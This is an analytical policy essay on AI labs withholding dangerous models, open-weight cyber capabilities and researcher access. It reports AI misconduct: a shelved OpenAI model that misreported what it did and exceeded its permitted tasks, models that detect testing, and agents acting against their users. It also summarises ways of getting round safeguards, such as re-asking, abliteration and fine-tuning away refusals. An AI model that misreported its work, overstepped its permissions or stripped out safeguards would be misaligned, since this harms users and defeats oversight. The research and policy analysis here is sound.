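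A lab's claim that its model is dangerous can also be used against it in court. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If a developer has publicly called its model dangerous, it is easier to prove that it acted knowingly. Withholding the model from the public reduces a different legal risk, because fewer users means fewer accidents that could lead to lawsuits. Anthropic warns investors that customers might sue over damage done by an AI agent even if they set it up and supervised it themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

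### How much a danger claim should move an outsider

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then hears that its developer is withholding it. How much this should change her mind depends on how often developers withhold harmless models. Bayes' theorem gives

new odds = old odds × P(withhold | dangerous) / P(withhold | harmless).

If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If developers withhold 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, learning that the model was withheld triples the odds to 0.75 and raises the probability to 0.75/1.75, or 43%. If publicity and scarce chips lead developers to withhold 50% of harmless models instead of 20%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2 and the probability rises to 23%.

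| Belief before the announcement | Withholding is 1.2 times likelier if the model is dangerous | 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 23% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 91% |

Commey describes a private developer as maximising its profit minus the share χ of the resulting harm that it bears itself. The developer therefore withholds a model when its share of the harm would exceed the profit it would lose. If χ is 10%, its share would be $1 billion for a dangerous model that would do $10 billion of harm if released, and $20 million for a less dangerous one that would do $200 million.

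| Profit lost by withholding | Dangerous model | Harmless model | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Withheld | Withheld | Nothing, because the developer would withhold either |
| $500 million | Withheld | Released | Which kind of model it is |
| $2 billion | Released | Released | Nothing, because the developer would release either |

Withholding is therefore a strong signal that a model is dangerous only when it costs enough to deter a developer with a harmless model from doing the same. If it costs too much, the developer releases even a dangerous model. In the last row, the developer keeps $2 billion in profit and leaves other people with $9 billion of harm.

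Checking developers' claims improves the signal without this drawback. If a developer that exaggerates has a 50% chance of being found out and would lose $300 million if exposed, exaggerating has an expected cost of $150 million, while telling the truth carries no penalty. Even the cheap withholding in the first row would then distinguish the two models, because the developer would no longer withhold the harmless one.

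Independent evidence also makes the developer's motives less important. Suppose an outside test gives a result that is ten times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. That result alone raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 71%. If the test result and the decision to withhold are independent evidence, adding the decision raises the probability to 75% if it is a weak signal and to 88% if it is a stronger one. Without the test, those figures are 23% and 43%, so disagreement about the developer's motives matters more.

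### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly while it was withholding Mythos Preview, reaching $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

Revenue rose by nearly 150% in the second quarter, when the public could use a Mythos-class model for only about four days before Fable 5 went offline. It rose by 45% in the third quarter, when the public could use one throughout.

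The figures show that Anthropic could withhold a model and still grow, but not that withholding caused any of the growth. The surge began before the April announcement, with sales growing 58% in March alone. The third quarter was slower, which thezvi blames on unpopular Opus models, customers' objections to Fable's data-retention rule and strong competition from OpenAI. The figures also don't show how much more the company would have earned by releasing the model in April.

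They also don't show how strong a signal the April decision was, which depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose by it at the time. If Anthropic already knew that it lacked the chips to serve the public, it expected to lose little, and outsiders should not read much into the decision.

### The share listing

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus did not deter buyers. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed, and when trading began on 19 November the opening price valued it at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

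Those warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages in the version Anthropic filed on 26 October, and they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In an earlier draft they took up about 80 of 261 pages, compared with 38 of 277 for SpaceX. But length is poor evidence of danger. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. A company can get into legal trouble for leaving a risk out but rarely for including one, so it has reason to list dangers it considers remote.

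Some specific admissions are more informative because they are awkward for a company that sells itself on its judgement. In them, Anthropic in effect tells investors not to rely fully on premise 6. It says it cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. It says models may recognise when they are being tested, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. It also warns that some abilities may be discovered only after release, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

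According to the prospectus, a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders cannot force them to release a model. The founders still face financial pressure because Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A 1% fall in the shares would cost them around $1.5 billion.

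On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but making the promise required no sacrifice, and Anthropic had dropped a more specific one nine months earlier. Outsiders will learn more about the company's commitment when keeping the promise hurts its business. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

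### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. OpenAI was concerned about how the model itself behaved, whereas Anthropic in April had mainly feared what people would do with its model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

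The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at handling complex jobs by itself, and it was less inclined to give up on work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and respect for limits. OpenAI wants a model that keeps going when a task gets hard but stops when it lacks permission, and training it to persist may make it less likely to stop.

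OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of the decision. It lost a planned upgrade to ChatGPT and to Codex, its programming tool, and had to announce this the day before its annual developer conference. But it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it had added two smaller models to the range the week before. It also said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and hoped to build some of them on the same base model. OpenAI therefore lost the extra revenue from a better version until a replacement is ready, rather than the revenue from a whole product line.

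OpenAI's decision is a more credible signal than Anthropic's in one respect, because it seems less likely to have been made for publicity. Announcing that a model is brilliant at hacking is also a boast, but few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. OpenAI had also promoted GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at staying within its authorised scope, so it was admitting to a step backwards on something it had advertised.

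OpenAI still had reasons to shelve the model that had little to do with public safety. A Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. Unreliable reporting is also a product defect, and a business that expected complaints and refunds might have held the model back for that reason alone. In this case, commercial caution and safety both favored withholding the model, but that won't always happen.

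However, outsiders can't check OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. Jain said it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify them. OpenAI has published a set of alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra. It could publish the shelved model's scores on the same tests, including how far each fell below the bar, without helping any attacker.

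The outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but disliked how the company had made it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, which matters if OpenAI reuses the base model. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that it is impossible to tell from the published information how likely this model was to cause harm.

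Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed. He wants governments to lead in setting enforceable rules, and said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". OpenAI's decision to shelve one model is a small counterexample, but he is right that nothing obliges the company to do the same next time.

### The charge that danger is marketing

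Critics can call the Mythos announcement marketing and still accept that Anthropic's staff may have believed every word of it. A company chooses which true things to say about a model, and it will tend to publicise the alarming ones if they also impress customers. It may leave out others, such as the false-positive rate that Khlaaf and Marcus criticised Anthropic for omitting. Schneier objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Executives at rival companies could add that restricting a model makes an ordinary advance look unique, although they also have products to sell.

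In *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab says the striking thing is how much everyone relies on the judgement of a few private actors who don't answer to the public. His criticism holds even if the danger is exactly as Anthropic described it. A sincere developer can still be mistaken, and its sincerity doesn't give the people affected by its mistakes a way to object.

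Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator, mostly accepted the charge that withholding a model is marketing, but still sided with Anthropic. He wrote in April that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution to be warranted this time. He could cite people with no model to promote who had seen AI security work improve. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously poor for months, then suddenly became good about a month before Anthropic's announcement. His account is useful evidence because he was judging the reports himself. But it concerns AI tools in general, so it better supports the claim that AI hacking had become dangerous than the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous.

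Anthropic's mixed motive is a good reason to discount its unsupported statements, including its choice of which facts to stress, but it does not make those statements false. Nor does it weaken evidence from outside the company, such as an exploit that other people can run or the British government's tests. The critics' case is strongest where Anthropic offered only its word, as it did for most of its findings in April.

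### The profits of early and open release

Suspicion of companies that withhold models should extend to those that release them. Commey points out that companies can also release models more openly than is good for society. Publishing a model's weights can make a competitor's product less valuable, attract developers who build on the model, or establish it as a technical standard. The company gets these benefits, while the victims of misuse bear most of the harm. Meta defends its open Llama models partly by citing what customers save, and it acknowledges that wide adoption benefits Meta too. Its claims about the safety of openness therefore deserve as much skepticism as Anthropic's claims about danger.

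Companies that keep their weights private are similarly tempted to release early or loosen their safeguards. In early September, shortly before it was expected to publish its prospectus, Anthropic told customers that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's more sober tone. Many of the old interruptions were mistakes, so the change may simply have been an improvement. But if danger were what attracted investors, a company about to list would have had little reason to advertise fewer restrictions.

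A release can also mislead outsiders about whether a model is safe. In the earlier example, developers release 40% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones, so a release should lower an outsider's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 11%. If competition leads developers to release 76% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones, the estimate should fall only to 19%.

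Stronger liability would bring a developer's interests closer to the public's by increasing the share of the harm that it bears. If χ rose from 10% to 30% in the earlier example, the dangerous model would cost its developer $3 billion, so the developer would withhold it even if that meant giving up $2 billion in profit. It would still release the harmless one. But a developer that pays for the attacks its model makes possible, and earns nothing when outsiders use the model to fix flaws, will withhold some models that the public would be better off having.

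## Open weights as an alternative

If liability or caution leads a developer to withhold a model that the public would be better off having, outsiders have no remedy under controlled access. Open weights would provide one, because anyone could download the model without passing a verification programme. Premise 7 holds that no less restrictive alternative does as well as controlled access, and open weights are the alternative that leaves the developer with the least control.

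### What publishing the weights changes

Most of the advantages of open weights come from running a model on one's own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions privacy, because no data goes back to the developer, and the freedom to adapt the model to a particular task. A local copy is also dependable, because the developer can't switch it off. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June. The Stimson Center adds that countries outside the West can adapt open models cheaply to their own needs.

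Researchers with a model's weights can record the calculations behind an answer, change them and see how the answer changes. Some of AISI's own safety research depends on this. Open weights also make experiments repeatable, whereas a developer may alter or retire a hosted model before another laboratory can check a result. But the weights don't show how the model acquired an ability. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training data and code.

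A publisher that releases a model's weights gives up monitoring, classifiers, bans and recall. The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often undo. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by asking again a few times. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, according to Özcan and colleagues. After Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every user. The publisher of an open model can issue a corrected version, but attackers will keep the old one.

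### Restricting only the most capable models

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept most of the benefits of openness but think some future models will be too risky to publish, at least for a time. Their main worry is that a developer who underestimates a model's danger cannot take the release back. They also look for other ways to get the same benefits. For example, outside auditors can examine a model whose weights aren't public, and people can have a say in how a company runs its model without having their own copies.

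Critics of open weights also doubt the comparison with open-source software, where a volunteer who spots a bug can write a fix that protects everyone who updates. If a published model is good at breaking into hospital computer networks, there may be no bug to fix, and the people who want that ability won't install a version without it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics must show marginal risk, not just that an open model can help with something harmful. Most of the misuse studies they reviewed had not done so. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists the five properties that Kapoor and colleagues think distinguish open models: broader access, more room for customisation, local use, no recall and no monitoring.

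Supporters of restriction can reply that evidence of harm comes too late when a release is irreversible. Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far should not be treated as evidence of safety. Supporters of openness can answer that the possibility of future harm could be used to justify restrictions without limit, and that the fears about GPT-2 did not come true.

Which argument is better depends on whether equally capable open models already exist. If they do, withholding another protects almost nobody, and it is reasonable to demand evidence of added harm. A model that is clearly ahead of every substitute can have no record of harm before its release, so the developer has to decide based on test results.

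### How far open models lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Interconnects, a publication that follows open models, puts the gap on the same index at three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It cautions that such comparisons use simple standard set-ups instead of the programming tools that developers train their models to use.

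In July, AISI measured the lag in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from a small number of simulated networks. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

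Open models were also cheaper to run. The table uses AISI's figures, which are based on advertised prices. The cost per task covers only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Open model | Closed model it matched on short tasks | Lag | Cost per solved task, open and closed | Cost of a 100-million-token network attack, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
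| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if each has some chance of success. V4-Pro didn't get as far through the simulated network as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so all 71 attempts might stall in the same place. The prices also leave out the attacker's labour and the cost of getting into the target's network, as Commey notes.

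### Whether an open Mythos Preview appeared

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a lag of four to seven months implies an open model of similar ability between early August and early November. AISI had warned against this extrapolation because the lag it measured might not hold for the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. If open models stayed four to seven months behind that trend, rather than behind Mythos Preview itself, they would not match Mythos Preview until some time between March and June 2027.

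A candidate, GLM-5.3, arrived much sooner. Z.ai, which also made GLM-5.2, announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That schedule would put the release of the weights in late August, about 20 weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement.

How close GLM-5.3 came depends on the test. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (eWeek) gives Z.ai's own score on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, where a model has to write exploits for flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs in web pages. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits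 Times) describes how Irregular, a security research company, tested longer attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Who tested GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos Preview: 83.1% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| Multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test | Irregular |

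On ExploitBench the two models were 1.5 percentage points apart. Even if all the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would range from GLM-5.3 scoring 6 points lower to it scoring 3 points higher, so the result does not show which model is better. The attempts are probably not independent, because the benchmark has only 41 flaws and 410 attempts would be ten per flaw. GLM-5.3 could have reached fifty successes by exploiting five flaws every time or by exploiting most of them once.

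Estimates of the overall lag differ on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. CAISI put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, or level with those of roughly April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, closer to February and Opus 4.6.

Some of GLM-5.3's answers may also have been memorized. According to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, Irregular found that memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful searches for flaws that it examined. But memorization can't explain everything, because the model, working with Anthropic's researchers, found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page. The forecast based on the lag therefore came true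 for writing exploits, towards the early end of its range. The evidence that GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview at carrying out a long attack is much weaker.

Anthropic announced at the end of September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own restrictions were wise. Irregular's tests support their finding about GLM-5.3's safeguards, since the model did not refuse any of the offensive tasks.

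In late October Epoch AI reported a more practical danger. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox fix before every user has received the update, and GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working exploits for six releases of Firefox. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. These were all tests, so they don't show how many criminals have used the model successfully. Criminals were at least interested. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking.

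### Kimi K3 and the cost of using a download

Before GLM-5.3, another open model, Kimi K3, had seemed close to the frontier. Moonshot AI, also a Chinese company, announced it on 16 July and published its weights eleven days later. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It completed 17 steps on average, one more than Opus 4.6 and five fewer than Mythos Preview did in April. It also scored higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but never produced a complete exploit that would let an attacker run code of their choice.

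Few people could run Kimi K3 themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up all the memory of 35 accelerators that have 80 gigabytes each. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, whose weights the company published in 2025, runs on one such accelerator.

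If renting an accelerator costs $3 an hour, running a model on 64 of them costs $192 an hour, or about $9,200 for a weekend and $1.7 million for a year of continuous use. A criminal group might pay for the weekend, but a small hospital that wanted to monitor its own network all year could not afford to run the same model. In this case, publishing the weights could help attackers more than defenders, even though both can download them.

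Other companies can buy the hardware and sell access to an open model, so a user doesn't have to own 64 accelerators. But the user then sends data to a company that can monitor requests and close accounts, which weakens the case for open weights. Smaller versions also reduce the cost. Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's researchers got it to combine two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit. The work took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

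### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues offer a six-step method for judging whether an open model adds risk. In 2024, they applied it to the automated discovery of software flaws and concluded that the added risk was low. That was long before an open model could write a complete browser exploit, and the same steps lead to a different conclusion for GLM-5.3.

To identify the threat, an analyst has to say who would attack, whom and how. One example is a small criminal group that has some programming skill but no expert in exploits and wants to break into ordinary companies' computers. It would use GLM-5.3 to find flaws and turn them into attacks. Zhang recommends specifying such details before testing starts, and lists six that matter: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An attack by a state agency would need a separate analysis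 because the agency already employs experts.

The **existing risk** is the risk the group posed just before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Without open models, the group could buy exploits from other criminals, run older tools that feed a program random input until it crashes, or try to trick a commercial model into helping. It could also have downloaded GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which belong in the baseline because the question is what one more release would add.

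Companies already defend themselves by installing updates, isolating risky programs and watching for intruders. AI makes any delay in installing updates more dangerous. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them. The model also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code.

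**It is worth looking for evidence of marginal risk.** GLM-5.3 wrote a complete exploit in about 12% of its ExploitBench attempts, whereas Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws. If Kimi K3 had been equally good and the conditions the same, the chance of 41 failures in a row would have been less than 1 in 200. In another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have given the group something that earlier open models did not.

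**The case for open weights depends partly on how easily people can defend against the new risk.** Mozilla could remove much of the danger that Epoch AI found by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3 to search their own code for flaws. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Delangue's argument fits widely updated software such as Firefox, while Papadatos's fits old hospital equipment that nobody patches.

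**Uncertainties and assumptions.** The tests show that an attack is more likely to succeed, but they don't measure how many more people would try one. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Neither ExploitBench nor Irregular's scenarios reproduces a company with alert staff. The analysis also assumes that the criminal group could not get past the safeguards of a better commercial model.

On this evidence, GLM-5.3 added a real but unmeasured risk from unskilled attackers. By the same reasoning, the case against publishing Mythos Preview's weights was stronger in April than in September. In April, publishing them would have given criminals an ability they could not download anywhere. By September, it would have added much less to the threat of automated exploits, because criminals could already use GLM-5.3.

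### Making the weights safer before release

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out the worst that people could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI trained one version, with access to web browsing, on biology tasks relevant to creating a threat, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text. It then compared both versions with other models.

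The maliciously trained versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. Zhang reports that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, and that other leading open models did about as well. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

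This is a much better test than checking whether an unmodified model refuses harmful requests, because attackers will modify the model. But it measures the danger without reducing it, and OpenAI could not test training methods or tools that didn't exist yet. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI could monitor o3's users but nobody can monitor every copy of gpt-oss.

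Comparing each release with existing open models can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each release allows only 10% more harm than the last, each developer can call the marginal risk small, but after twelve releases the possible harm would be about three times as great (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). Comparing every new model with the open models available on a fixed earlier date would reveal the increase.

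Removing a model's refusals can take little effort. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers applied *abliteration* to GLM-5.3, a technique that finds and suppresses the pattern in a model's internal calculations that leads to refusals. The altered model refused less but could still do most of its normal work. An attacker who only wants an already capable model to stop refusing doesn't need anything as elaborate as OpenAI's training.

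In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing text about biological threats from the training data. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a classifier to examine those documents more closely. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full set. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

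The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as post-training safeguards had withstood. Abliteration would not help an attacker here, because it removes a model's refusals but does not supply knowledge the model lacks.

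But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so an attacker with a search engine or the right papers could still get help. The experiment also used small models, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Filtering is probably less useful against hacking, because a model that can repair code needs much of the knowledge required to attack it. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to later training. Z.ai let it practise security tasks, and its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Removing hacking manuals from the base model's training data might not have prevented that. AISI concluded in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk.

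### Tiered openness and one developer's restraint

Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than on ideology or commercial pressure. They propose tiers between open and closed, with independent evaluators to set safety thresholds and governments to enforce the rules. A simple version might look like this:

| Result of tests, including tests after malicious fine-tuning | Form of release |
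|---|---|
| No more dangerous than open models from a fixed earlier date | Publish the weights |
| More dangerous, but defenders can repair the weaknesses it exploits | Offer hosted access first, then publish the weights once defenders have reached an agreed target or deadline |
| More dangerous, with no adequate defence in prospect | Offer hosted access only, with outside researchers admitted |

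A developer would have to repeat the assessment as circumstances changed. Commey suggests reopening the decision when new foreign weights are released, running costs fall sharply, or evidence emerges that people have removed a model's safeguards. The developer could then move a model up the table if a substitute appeared, but could never move a published model down.

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 resembled the middle row. The company gave selected security partners access first and promised to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. One observer quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. But at the baseline speeds in Commey's formula, defenders would finish first in a two-week window only about 9% of the time. Z.ai also could not reserve any functions for verified users once other people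 had the weights and could remove the model's refusals.

Tiers also do little if developers can ignore them. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that no common standard existed, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models does not currently cover open ones. In any case, American rules would have limited force against a company in Beijing.

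In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. He was right about where open models were heading, but his claim was premature. GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, roughly matched Opus 4.6, which could rarely turn a flaw into a working exploit. By keeping the weights of Mythos Preview private, Anthropic delayed a freely modifiable model with similar exploit-writing skill by about 20 weeks.

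At Commey's baseline speed, about 62% of defenders would have finished their work in that time, or about 80% if Z.ai had waited another 90 days. The open-source projects in Glasswing were far slower. Anthropic could decide when the defenders' head start began, but another company ended it by publishing.

Anthropic can repeat the delay with each new model, as long as it stays ahead of open-weight models. Each delay keeps the most dangerous abilities out of general circulation for a few months, which is worthwhile if defenders use that time. The delay cannot justify restricting an older model indefinitely, because it ends once people can download an equivalent.

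## Access for independent researchers

Once people can download a comparable model, any researcher with the hardware can study it. Until then, outsiders know only what the developer of the withheld model publishes or lets them find out. *Independent research access* means that outside researchers can test a model and publish their results without the developer's approval. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so this gives attackers very little, and the developer would no longer be the only source of evidence about the model. The more the developer lets researchers examine and report, the more this access could make up for what the public loses when a model is withheld.

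### What each level of access can answer

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send queries and read the answers will miss a lot. They distinguish this *black-box* access from *white-box* access, which includes the weights and the model's internal calculations, and from *outside-the-box* access to material such as training data, documents and the developer's own test results. The table divides these types of access further.

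| Level of access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often does the version on sale give harmful help? | Is the model unable to do what it refuses to do? |
| Queries with safeguards off | How well does the model perform dangerous tasks? | Is it holding back, or would a little more training make it much better? |
| Fine-tuning | What could someone get out of the model by training it further? | Which internal processes produce the behaviour? |
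| Weights and activations (the results of the model's internal calculations) | Does the model process a test differently from real work? | What in its training caused this? |
| Training records and staff | Where did a behaviour come from, and what did the developer know about it? | What will the public do with the model? |

If a model refuses 1,000 requests to write an exploit, a researcher can't tell from the refusals alone whether it is able to write one. The developer can switch off the classifiers that block such requests, but the model may still refuse because of its training. Fine-tuning can remove these trained refusals. The group that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and said it could not reliably judge the model's risky abilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning.

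Access to the weights also lets researchers attack the safeguards more systematically. They can calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the probability of a forbidden answer, instead of guessing at wordings. A failed search of this kind is better evidence of safety than a few hundred failed guesses.

Researchers need training records to answer some questions about the developer. A log can show that an agent cheated, but not whether the developer had been rewarding it for cheating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR asked developers to let outside investigators run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

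Most research needs less access than this. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) recommends a research API, which would give researchers more control over a hosted model, and more information about it, than customers have. For instance, researchers need to know exactly which version they are testing and whether the developer is weakening its answers, as Anthropic initially planned to do secretly with Fable 5.

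Deeper access carries risks. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used a closed model's fine-tuning service to remove the model's protections. But a provider can detect such an attack and revoke access. Toh and Jain still want auditors to have structured access to all but the least capable models. Casper and colleagues think developers can limit leaks by supervising auditors on site, giving them secure tools and binding them by contract.

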